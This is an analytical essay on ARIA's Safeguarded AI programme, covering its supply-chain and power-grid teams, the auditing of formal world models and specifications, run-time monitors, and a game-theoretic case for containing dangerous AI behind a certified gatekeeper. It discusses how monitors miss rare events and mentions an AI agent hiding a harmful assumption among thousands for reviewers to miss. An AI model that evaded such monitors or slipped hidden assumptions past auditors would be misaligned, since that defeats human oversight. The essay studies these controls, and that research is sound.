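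The call excluded verified software on other grounds. A specification for software can describe the program's own behaviour, so it needs no separate world model. Dalrymple considered the area highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, but left it out because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change such perceptions. ARIA turned to verified software only in 2026. If adoption is the bottleneck, the exclusion is awkward, because software was probably the quickest place to find out whether customers want proofs. A software company owns its code and doesn't need anyone else's operating data.

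### Nine teams working by hand

ARIA funded nine teams in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. Four of them show how wide a range of problems the programme took on:

- HASH, a startup whose software combines and analyses company data, studied chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains with Oxford computer scientists, in a project it introduced in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025).
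- An Oxford engineering team worked on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in Britain's power grid. Its project is called SAGEflex.
- Oxford computer scientists worked on AI that manages business processes.
- Mind Foundry, an AI company, and the engineering consultancy WSP explored AI for maintaining ageing bridges, roads and buildings.

The teams had until the end of March 2026 to draft or find models and specifications without the programme's tools. They also had to collect data or simulators, design tests for future controllers, identify whose agreement a deployment would need and propose a believable path to it. Dalrymple planned to judge product developers partly on whether they obtained the data they needed. He expected confidentiality to be a problem, so he planned to agree with each team on what it could share with the rest of the programme. ARIA also asked for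 a licence to use the teams' data in its research on tools and machine learning.

The business-process team planned to use PRISM, an existing program that calculates probabilities in models of random systems. For instance, an AI system might decide which insurance claims go to a specialist, and PRISM could calculate the chance that an urgent claim waits too long. A team can therefore start verifying without ARIA's new language if the process has a manageable number of states. The plan doesn't show how well this would work for a large company's processes.

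### What HASH learned from the drug industry

HASH's project is called SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management). By April 2025 its researchers had interviewed more than 35 people, as Pickering (2025) reported in *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*. By the end of the year they had held over a hundred interviews with more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* presents the main results. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes, turned the processes into mathematical models with the Oxford researchers, and generated synthetic data so that it could build prototypes without companies' private records.

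The pharmaceutical industry seems to fit the criteria well. Many medicines spoil outside a narrow temperature range, and companies often can't send one country's stock to another even when the medicine is chemically identical. Mistakes can harm patients. HASH cites an estimate by the health-data company IQVIA that temperature problems alone cost the industry more than $35bn a year.

The people interviewed largely agreed about what was wrong with their supply chains but not about AI. Some companies wanted supply chains that would detect and fix disruptions with almost no human help, while others were trying out AI for meeting minutes. Many interviewees wanted to check, approve and change what an AI system proposed, and didn't want full automation soon.

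One finding directly supports the programme's argument. Even when an AI tool rarely made mistakes, users often repeated its analysis by hand because they couldn't trace its reasoning, so the tool added to their work. A certificate they trusted could make some of this checking unnecessary, but it would show only that a recommendation stays within the limits, not why the AI chose it. HASH also found that planners routinely correct their software for things it leaves out, such as an expected tariff or the effect of Covid on old sales figures. They would want to correct a world model too, and each change could invalidate the certificate.

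These corrections also make the baseline harder to measure. A certified system would have to beat the software's plan after an experienced planner has corrected it, and the planner may not have recorded why.

### Why data comes before the proof

HASH says the most consistent barrier to pilots is getting usable data. Some factory machines store data only locally, and some applications need new sensors. The other barriers are knowledge that exists only in experts' heads, suppliers who can't or won't share information, rules protecting confidential data, and companies too busy replacing their main business software to take on an experiment.

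HASH has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since its product brings scattered data together and it offers the product free to pilot partners. Still, the finding comes from many interviews, and it's plausible for an industry that outsources much of its production and keeps much of its planning logic in spreadsheets.

A simple example shows why better proofs can't make up for missing data. Suppose a refrigerated package starts a customs delay at 5°C, warms by 0.25°C an hour and must stay below 8°C. It can wait for 12 hours. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ hours, the chance of spoilage is

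$$P(\text{delay} > 12) = e^{-12/m}$$

With a mean of four hours, the risk is 5%. If the company has records of only 20 such delays, averaging four hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 2.7 to 6.5 hours, so the risk could be from about 1% to 16%. With 2,000 records and the same average, the range would be 4.4% to 5.7%. The proof takes one line in either case. A cautious verifier with 20 records would have to allow for a risk of 16%, and no modelling language or theorem prover could reduce that figure.

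The safety rules in this example are also a problem. HASH proposes that a temperature controller must always detect when a shipment leaves its permitted range and must never let a spoiled product reach a customer. If a sensor can fail without warning, no controller can guarantee either. The rules then have to limit the probability of each failure, and somebody has to choose acceptable limits.

HASH recommends a path with six steps:

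1. Bring the company's data together.
2. Write down how people make decisions.
3. Monitor operations.
4. Predict problems and generate scenarios.
5. Recommend actions after simulating their consequences, with a person approving each one.
6. Automate suitable decisions.

The guarantee is about the effects of actions, so it becomes useful only at the fifth step. Since the first four steps are valuable in themselves, a company could take them with ordinary AI and stop. That would be a mild version of the outcome Dalrymple's sceptic predicts.

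### Millions of devices on one grid

Thomas Morstyn, who leads SAGEflex, instead calls the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in power systems. According to the University of Oxford announcement, the project aims to coordinate millions of household and community devices with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns its own behaviour by trial and reward while the others learn theirs. Small changes in when devices use power could free up as much energy as several large power stations produce.

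Safety is hard because decisions that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Suppose 100 cars on a street can each charge at 7 kilowatts, and the local transformer can carry 500. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight, every charger may learn to start then, and together they would draw 700 kilowatts. The specification therefore has to limit the load on the transformer, and the world model has to include how the chargers react to the same price.

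The team planned to write such specifications, a series of test problems, and software for comparing and scaling up control methods. The series might begin with a single battery and grow to cover a street, a town and eventually the whole country. Such a series fits the scalability criterion well, but it again raises the problem of certifying systems with many variables.

Morstyn's diagnosis and HASH's could both be right. A grid operator has physical equations and constant measurements, so the lack of a guarantee may be the main thing stopping it. A drug company, by contrast, depends on suppliers it can't observe. The evidence for the two claims differs, though. HASH published its list of barriers after a year of interviews, whereas Morstyn was explaining why he started his project. Oxford's announcement states aims but reports no results, so it can't show whether operators would accept the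 method once it had a guarantee.

### Companies that are not ready for either kind of AI

HASH's interviews are good evidence about what has to happen before adoption. But nobody had a working certified controller to offer the interviewees, so their answers are weak evidence about what companies would choose once they could get one. People who want human approval today may change their minds after a system has worked for a year, or they may refuse it even with a proof.

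Most of the barriers that HASH found also affect ordinary AI. Dalrymple's sceptic expects companies to adopt ordinary AI instead of certified AI, but many of them are not yet ready to let any AI make decisions. Ordinary AI still has an advantage while data are poor, because a language model can suggest an answer from a few emails and an old spreadsheet, whereas a verifier needs explicit probabilities and a clear rule about what counts as harm. In the operator's calculation above, poor data raise the cost of the world model but barely change the cost of ordinary AI.

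Better tools would remove only some of the barriers. An AI interviewer and a good interface could help experts put what they know into a formal model, a task that took HASH a year of interviews and workshops. Neither would make a supplier open its records. Ammann suggests addressing part of that problem with certificates that outsiders can check without seeing the private information behind them. A supplier could then prove, without revealing its customers, that 99% of its recorded deliveries arrived on time. The proof would show that the supplier had calculated the figure correctly, but not that its records were accurate.

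SAILS therefore points to data and modelling effort as the immediate obstacles, with a lack of trust becoming important later. Ammann puts more weight on trust, writing that people fail to adopt beneficial AI "because the trust is not there". To test these explanations, a company with clean data could run a pilot in which two groups of planners receive the same AI recommendations, but only one group receives certificates with them. It could then compare how often each group accepted the recommendations and how much work each group repeated by hand. If the certificates made no difference, a lack of the kind of trust a proof provides would not be the obstacle.

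HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026. It chose uses that needed few new sensors and involved decisions people already understood well. That is sensible for a first attempt, but successful pilots would make the rest of the industry look more ready than it is.

### Asking for tools that nobody has seen

People are bad at describing tools they have never used. A planner who knows only spreadsheets may ask for a better spreadsheet, and a requirement from early 2025 may reflect what AI could do at the time. HASH notes that cheaper or more reliable AI methods appear within months. The first phase could therefore have led ARIA to build the wrong tools.

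Dalrymple started early so that the toolmakers could still act on what they learned. That reason is stronger for some of the teams' work than for the rest. A medicine's temperature limits, a transformer's capacity and a good test problem stay the same whatever software people use, but opinions about screens or how much to automate go out of date much faster.

HASH's experience suggests that the early start did some good. Its founders told ARIA (2026) that the company works on both the programme's interfaces and its supply-chain application. Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, writes that the programme has produced Petrinaut, an open-source library for a type of Petri net that combines operations with physical uncertainty. Such a net can model a shipment that moves from warehouse to aircraft at a random time while its temperature changes continuously. HASH's own platform now uses the library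 for supply-chain models, so an application and a tool have developed together. However, Petrinaut covers only the modelling part of the toolkit, and this user is a company inside the programme.

Other teams had less direct influence on the tools, and their projects were due to end well over a year before the finished software was due. Since dropping the second phase, ARIA has been considering extensions for only a few first-phase teams. Without an extension or a second role like HASH's, a team may never find out whether the finished tools do what it asked for.

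## The case that deciding and checking what to prove is the bottleneck

Suppose a drug company has complete data, good tools and a delivery controller with a valid safety proof. Its medicines can still spoil if nobody included customs strikes in the world model, or if the specification limits temperature but not vibration. No proof can show that the model matches the real supply chain or that the specification covers everything people care about.

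A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. According to its world model, a controller causes a disaster with a probability of at most one in 10,000. There is also a one in 50 chance that the model or the specification has a serious omission, and nobody knows the risk in that case. The best upper limit on the total risk is then

$$0.02 + 0.98\times 0.0001 \approx 2.01\%$$

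A proof a hundred times stronger would lower this limit to 2.00%, whereas halving the chance of an omission would lower it to 1.01%.

Dalrymple's workflow called for humans to audit every model and specification, with help from interfaces built in the Scaffolding area. The plan therefore included the search for omissions, but did not give it a separate technical area.

Critics make three claims that are easy to confuse: nobody can model the world accurately enough, nobody can define harm formally, and humans can't check what AI systems write. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, engineers might model a power grid accurately even if its customers disagree about which blackouts are acceptable.

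### A proven program that returns nothing

The problem is easiest to see in software, where there is hardly any outside world to model. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or only the numbers that appeared once (1, 3, 4). A programmer could prove a program correct for either meaning.

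Omissions are harder to notice than ambiguities. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. For input lists $a$ and $b$, the result $r$ must contain no element twice, and every $x$ must satisfy

$$x\in r \;\Rightarrow\; (x\in a \,\wedge\, x\in b)$$

A useless program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no wrong elements and no repeats. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ adds the missing condition that every shared element must appear in the result. Expert reviewers had rated the original specification "strong".

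An automated check found the omission. It takes a test with a known right answer, alters the answer, and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, a check might look like this:

| Proposed answer | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 3, 3 | rejects | rejects |
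| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

The original specification catches only half of the wrong answers. Across the full evaluation, the method found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

Lahiri writes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, and he calls validating specifications "the central bottleneck" for reliable AI-written code. A specification for a power grid could also leave out something essential. If it requires only that the frequency stays within limits, a controller can meet it by disconnecting every customer.

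### Dickson's case against modelling the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a comparable proof about any machine's effects in the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified that the landing software for the Mars rover Perseverance was free of certain bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect verification would therefore reduce a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

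He also points to driverless cars. Their makers have strong reasons to prove them safe and have spent heavily on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Dickson's most detailed example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed an AI system that would approve a DNA sequence only if its risk of harmful use stayed below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating years of a virus's activity inside a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

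Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar conclusion in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, although he likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library. He says a world model, a specification and a verifier don't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

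Even proofs about software depend on physical assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a proof about a neural network may treat its numbers as exact, although a computer rounds them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

Some of Dickson's criticism is too strong. He describes the approach as guaranteeing zero failures, but Martinez Suñe objected in a comment on the essay that the safety specification may allow a small probability of harm. In another comment, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but expected the case for formal methods to change with stronger adversaries and with AI systems much better at mathematics.

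Dalrymple and colleagues make two general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and outsiders can then challenge those assumptions. But Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling also makes some of them explicit, with much less effort, so the reply doesn't show that a full formal model is worth building.

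Their other reply is that AI systems able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need accurate models of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This seems weaker, because a dangerous plan requires understanding only one way to cause harm, while a safety guarantee has to cover all of them. A dangerous AI system could also use a model that no human can read, and correct its plan as it goes.

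### Bounds over many models instead of one true model

Ammann wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* before she became the programme's director. She argues that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For instance, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. She wants a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows everything that can happen and possibly much else. Modellers then don't need the complete data about the starting state that Dickson had assumed they would need.

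The difficulty is choosing how much dependence between failures to allow. Suppose a town loses power only if two lines fail on the same day, and each line fails with a probability of at most 0.5% a day. If the failures are independent, the risk of a blackout is at most 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, well within a limit of one in 10,000. But one storm could bring down both lines. If the modeller puts no limit on dependence, the risk could be as high as 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit, and no controller can reduce it.

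A model that covers too narrow a range of conditions may exclude what actually happens, but widening the range may make every controller fail. Choosing the range requires more knowledge of storms, which better proof methods don't provide.

Ammann's answer on DNA is an example of a useful rough bound. She would check each protein that a virus can make against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the sequence passes. This would reject some useful gene therapies, but it needs far less computing than Dickson's simulation of a body. However, it only rules out infection, and the specification in the original proposal also covers toxic substances.

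In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro suggested the simpler approach of having synthesis machines make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would then have to show only that nobody can make the machine produce anything else, and the board would handle all the difficult biology.

Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most humans. She notes that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot is good evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how wrong they might be.

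In a comment on her reply, a critic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to think such bounds could be both sound and informative, and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought it unfair to expect one less than a year after the framework paper. One grid controller whose certified risk matched years of operating records would do more to settle the dispute than further argument.

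### Watching for departures from the model

Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a run-time monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the world model allows. If they don't match, a simpler backup controller takes over. The critic in the comments liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless with a real guarantee. That is a little unfair, since the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

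In the small grid from the discussion of certificates, the controller halves a deviation of up to 0.2 hertz at each step. The model assumes disturbances of at most 0.1, and a deviation of 0.5 is unsafe. If a disturbance of 0.3 arrives, the deviation can reach 0.4. The monitor detects that the model was wrong, and the backup takes over while the grid is still safe. A disturbance of 0.45 could push the deviation to 0.55 in a single step, before the monitor could detect the problem.

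The backup also needs a proof that relies on weaker assumptions. If disturbances of 0.3 continue and the backup only halves the deviation, the deviation can reach 0.5 at the next step. The backup would have to do something more drastic, such as disconnecting some customers. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point with the example of a self-driving car. Switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the car needs a backup with its own, more cautious world model.

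Monitoring works poorly for rare events. In the two-line example, independence implies that both lines fail together at most once in 40,000 days. If storms make the true rate one in 1,000 days, there is still a 69% chance of a year without a double failure. The blackout itself may be the first sign that the model is wrong. A monitor could watch the weather and single-line failures for early signs, but only if somebody had thought of storms as a possible cause of double failures.

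Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a short period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier and gives operators a chance to update the model, but renewing the certificate doesn't reduce the risk from an error they never notice.

A monitor also can't detect a bad specification. If the controller cuts off a hospital exactly as the world model predicts, there is no mismatch to trigger an alarm.

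### Narrow domains avoid some of the problem of defining harm

Dickson uses misinformation to show how hard harm is to define. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Someone modelling a chatbot doesn't know whether its answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose mind to include in the model. Ammann quotes a related objection by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who argues that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty.

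Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends the approach for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains, where scientists already understand the system. There the specification only has to define which states the system must avoid, rather than everything people want, and engineers can specify good performance separately.

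Specifying the whole system instead of its parts also helps. Engineers can require that a self-driving car doesn't hit anyone, even though nobody can formally define what makes a group of pixels a pedestrian.

Even in a narrow domain, the specification may contain a proxy for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that normally tracks the real goal stops doing so once someone optimises for it. Suppose a grid specification limits the number of customers without power. That number is a reasonable measure of harm until a controller starts choosing which customers to disconnect. A hospital counts as one customer, so during a shortage the controller might disconnect it before a street of holiday homes.

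Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing from optimising the safety measure further. This reduces the pressure to exploit gaps in the specification but doesn't remove it. The controller is still optimised to perform well within the limits, and using any gap that saves money will improve its performance.

The critic in the comments complains more broadly that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue for its importance. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow systems could together provide broad protection, particularly of critical infrastructure. But proving that a grid controller is safe guarantees nothing about a company's chatbot. Dalrymple's case for an agreement among developers to use only certified AI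 depended on the revenue they could still earn under it, and the narrower the method, the less they would earn.

### The better levels depend on human audits

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges rely on their intuitions |
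| 2 | AI-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | written in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | causal models, possibly AI-written, that human experts fully audit | handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics | logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts |
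| 5 | none needed, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all of which humans audit |
| 6 | | handwritten and comprehensive |
| 7 | | everything people might want in every context |

The levels suggest that the approach does not need a perfect model or a complete theory of human values. A system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker one of the people around it. But the levels rank the possible benefits, not how likely anyone is to achieve them.

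Dalrymple's workflow, in which AI systems draft and humans audit, comes closest to level 3 for world models and level 5 for specifications. Both levels depend on the audits working. Whether people can check what AI writes is therefore a more urgent question for the programme than whether a perfect model is possible.

Lahiri's example is discouraging, since experts approved a two-line specification that an empty list satisfies. An AI-written model of a national grid could contain thousands of assumptions. To use invented numbers, if ten of 1,000 assumptions are wrong and a reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each mistake, the chance of finding all ten is 35%. A second, equally reliable reviewer working independently raises the chance of finding them all to 90%. If AI systems then write a model ten times as large with the same error rate, the chance that the two reviewers together find every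 mistake falls to 37%.

Not every mistake is dangerous, and reviewers can concentrate on the important parts. But real reviewers aren't independent, because they often share the same training and overlook the same things.

Tools can improve people's judgement. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several programs from a request, finds an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. People seem to judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. A similar tool could show grid engineers a storm in which two proposed specifications lead to different outcomes, then ask which outcome they would accept.

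This works only where the candidate specifications differ. If every AI-written specification counts a hospital as one ordinary customer, nothing prompts the tool to ask about hospitals. People from outside the project, or AI systems instructed to look for overlooked harms, may be more likely to raise the question.

### How far the programme agrees

Ammann accepts much of this argument in version 2.0 of the thesis. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans need to understand and audit. The programme's interface work is supposed to let a small human team direct and check a much larger number of AI agents.

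She wants the interfaces to help people move between informal ideas and formal models, and to help experts state what they know but have never written down. Auditing tools would look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would direct people's attention to the most important decisions and show where each change came from. She also lists run-time monitoring, so the programme is funding work on one of the main replies to its critics.

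ARIA describes the theory teams' task as finding new ways to represent different kinds of uncertainty, with the eventual goal of soundly over-approximating many application areas. If they succeed, modellers will be able to write down exactly how uncertain they are about, for example, how often storms bring down two power lines together, but they will still have to find out how often that happens.

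It is unclear how much money ARIA has devoted to deciding and checking what to prove. ARIA offered about 6% of the programme's budget for the first phase of the sociotechnical work, but the interfaces shared a funding call with the backend, and Ammann doesn't say how much of the money later meant for tooling was for auditing.

Petrinaut, the library HASH now uses, helps people write models. To learn whether such a tool also helps people find mistakes, ARIA could plant errors, as in the suggested comparison with Lean.

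Ammann doesn't expect better interfaces to remove the need for trustworthy AI. One of her open questions is how much the programme can rely on AI agents that turn out to be less aligned or reliable than expected. An agent that hides a harmful assumption among thousands of harmless ones has an advantage over the reviewer who must read them.

### Whose preferences go into the specification

A good interface can help someone express a risk limit, but it can't determine whose limit to use. Suppose three districts would accept one, two and 30 blackouts per 10,000 days. Two simple ways to combine these limits are to take the median, which is two, or the average, which is 11. A specification based on the average would allow more than five times as many blackouts as one based on the median, so a controller might be safe under the first specification but unsafe under the second.

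The sociotechnical call asked for research that would let society govern these systems through what ARIA called "public, representative input". ARIA says the members of its six teams come from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy, and are exploring how specifications and verification can reflect society's values. Ammann is interested in procedures for affected groups to discuss which risks are acceptable, and in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences, including when the groups are unsure what they want.

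Another problem is whether outsiders can trust a proof they didn't produce. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA machine could know that it matches the machine described in the proof and has no hidden back door or manufacturing fault. In her reply to critics, Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. In the 2026 thesis, she says that existing methods need further work before regulators and companies can rely on one another's proofs. She has therefore moved some way towards Dickson's view that such proofs won't be easy for everyone to check.

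In 2024 Dalrymple moved the sociotechnical work from machine learning to scaffolding, so it was in a different area when ARIA cancelled the machine learning award. Its six teams can continue to study how people should set risk limits. But they can't make a grid operator or an AI company adopt the procedures they recommend, and a controller can pass every proof under a risk limit that its operator chose alone.

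## What the revisions changed: the view of the bottleneck, or the goal

In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that proofs of safety would persuade rival AI developers to agree on how to use their most powerful systems. By May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, thought such an agreement was unlikely to come in time, and she aimed to make society harder to harm instead. The component that holds back one of these goals may not hold back the other, so ARIA could shift its funding without changing its view of which component was hardest.

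### An agreement to buy time

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple divides the development of AI into three phases. In the current phase, the main danger is misuse, and developers can respond with monitoring and better defences against jailbreaks. In the last phase, AI will be so capable that trying to contain it would be hubris. The gatekeeper was meant for the middle phase, when a system may be too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let people talk to, but a serious effort could still contain it. The contained system would design AI for narrow purposes, such as a controller for grid batteries.

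Dalrymple guessed that this middle period would last six or seven years if developers kept scaling as usual, and he wanted to lengthen it. Society would use the extra years to earn money from certified AI and to build defences against future rogue AI, such as software without exploitable bugs, and monitors that detect new pathogens on aircraft. Once the defences were good enough, developers could safely release superhuman AI agents.

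A developer who holds back alone will probably lose the race. Dalrymple's theory of change was that research could alter how much developers thought they would give up by holding back. Scientists would have to agree that the certified route was feasible, that it could make the world safe in under 15 years, and that it would yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. It would then be rational for each developer to cooperate, provided the others did too.

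### A game between two developers

Dalrymple supports this with a simple game in an appendix to the thesis. Each of two developers either waits, which means using superhuman AI only with guarantees until the defences are ready, or races with mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident, and the loser keeps 0.1. An accident is worth 0 to both. If a developer who waits wins, both receive roughly $\alpha$, because Dalrymple assumes that the winner would share the benefits. The value of $\alpha$ is

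$$\alpha=\alpha_0(1-\gamma^T)+\gamma^T,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{1.0533}$$

Here $T$ is the wait in years, and $\alpha_0$ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that certified AI earns during the wait. The factor $\gamma$ discounts future income by 5.33% a year, the Federal Reserve's interest rate when Dalrymple was writing. If the wait is 13 years and certified AI earns 6% of the value during it, $\alpha$ is 0.06 × 0.49 + 0.51, or about 0.54.

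Dalrymple also assumes that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident and certified AI a 0.6% chance. A developer who waits while the other races has a 5% chance of winning. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.

He hoped that after a successful programme the wait would really be ten years and certified AI would earn 16.9%, close to the 15% of the economy he mentions in the podcast. Then $\alpha$ is 0.66, and a developer's expected payoffs are:

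| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Developer races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer who races against a waiting rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.475, plus a little for when the rival wins and shares. Each developer does better by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is waiting or racing.

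Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines a Nash equilibrium as a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A stag hunt has two such equilibria, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does, so even complete success would have made Dalrymple's agreement possible without ruling out a race.

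### The borders between the three regions are curves

Dalrymple drew a chart with the length of the wait on one axis and the earnings on the other, and divided it into three regions. With his other assumptions fixed, the region depends only on $\alpha$:

| Region | $\alpha$ | What the developers face |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | below 0.28 | Both prefer a race to a joint wait |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.28 to 0.51 | Both prefer a joint wait, but each gains by racing whatever the other does |
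| Stag hunt | above 0.51 | Each prefers to wait if the other does |

In the August 2024 revision, the description of the chart for readers who can't see it contradicts itself. Dalrymple says the stag hunt covers waits of 14 years or less and earnings of 50% or more, but also that it contains the points for a successful programme, which have earnings of only 6% and 20% (a rounding of the appendix's 16.9%). Whoever wrote the description probably took the limits from the two ends of the stag hunt's curved border. The border starts at about 13 years for a certified route that earns nothing, and approaches 51% as the wait becomes endless. Between these ends, a shorter wait can make up for lower earnings.

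Putting the numbers into the formula gives:

| | Wait | Earnings | $\alpha$ | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |
| Thresholds in the theory of change | 15 years | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma |

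The chart is right, but its description is wrong. The thresholds of 15 years and 5% are also slightly too generous. With earnings of 5%, the wait could last at most about 14 years, and a 15-year wait would need earnings of nearly 9%.

The formula also shows that the length of the wait matters far more than the earnings. If developers still expected to earn only 3% but to wait 13 years instead of 30, $\alpha$ would be 0.52 and cooperation would be rational. Doubling the expected earnings while keeping the 30-year wait would give an $\alpha$ of 0.26, and developers would remain in deadlock. For cooperation to be rational with a 30-year wait, certified AI would have to earn about 37% of unconstrained AI's value. On Dalrymple's own assumptions, then, the main obstacle to an agreement was the belief that making the world safe would take decades. Profits from grids and supply chains would have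 done little to change the game unless they also led developers to expect the defences sooner.

### How much fear and trust the agreement needed

Dalrymple uses the 50% accident risk as a "minimally confident" assumption rather than an estimate, meaning that it commits him to as little as possible about whether mainstream AI goes wrong. The result depends heavily on this figure. A developer who puts the risk at 10% would accept a wait of only about two years with earnings of 6%.

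Waiting is easier to justify at a lower discount rate. At 1%, which Dalrymple considers for the distant future, a ten-year wait with earnings of 16.6% becomes rational once the accident risk exceeds about 9%. A government might use that rate when considering its citizens' grandchildren, but a company whose investors want a normal return would not.

Developers also need to trust each other. After a successful programme, when developers expect 13 years and 6%, a developer that waits gains only 0.03 if its rival also waits and loses 0.20 if the rival races. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the developer is at least about 87% sure that the rival will wait too. With four rivals, each independently 95% likely to keep the agreement, the chance that all four keep it is 81%, which is below that threshold. Dalrymple calls the need to know whether others are following the same path the "assurance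 dilemma". Certificates that rivals can check would help, but they can't reveal a secret project that has none.

### Dangerous AI on open sale

When ARIA dropped the second phase of cyber-physical applications in early 2026, it explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. This had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes.)

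The applications were meant to demonstrate an alternative to the general-purpose chat interface, which lets customers ask a model for almost anything. Under the gatekeeper plan, customers would get a certified product and never interact with the dangerous model itself. This arrangement protects the public only if nobody else is selling access to an equally dangerous model.

ARIA didn't name the models that had changed its mind, or say whether "openly available" meant paid access or weights that anyone can download. It gives some idea of the concern in its later cybersecurity call. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and expects such tools to become more widely available.

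The explanation is incomplete, because a dangerous model reaches the market only if a company also decides to release it. ARIA must therefore have misjudged both capabilities and companies' behaviour, and the second mistake is worse for the original plan. In Dalrymple's game, an outsider with a comparable model and no guarantees is much like a rival who breaks the agreement. If developers expect 13 years and 6%, a risk of more than about 13% that such an outsider appears makes waiting irrational.

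If anyone could buy dangerous AI, a certified grid controller would still save money and prevent accidents, but it would lose most of its strategic purpose, which was to help persuade developers that they could make do with certified AI for a while. ARIA doesn't make this argument. It says only that it can have more impact in cybersecurity, where the need is "most acute and most time-sensitive".

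### Defences without the extra time

In version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on improving "societal resilience" faster. She refers readers to the November 2025 interview for more on the changes, but Dalrymple doesn't mention international agreement there. ARIA has therefore published the new forecast without the reasons for it. The reasons may include open availability and faster progress, which leaves less time to reach an agreement even if governments are as willing as before.

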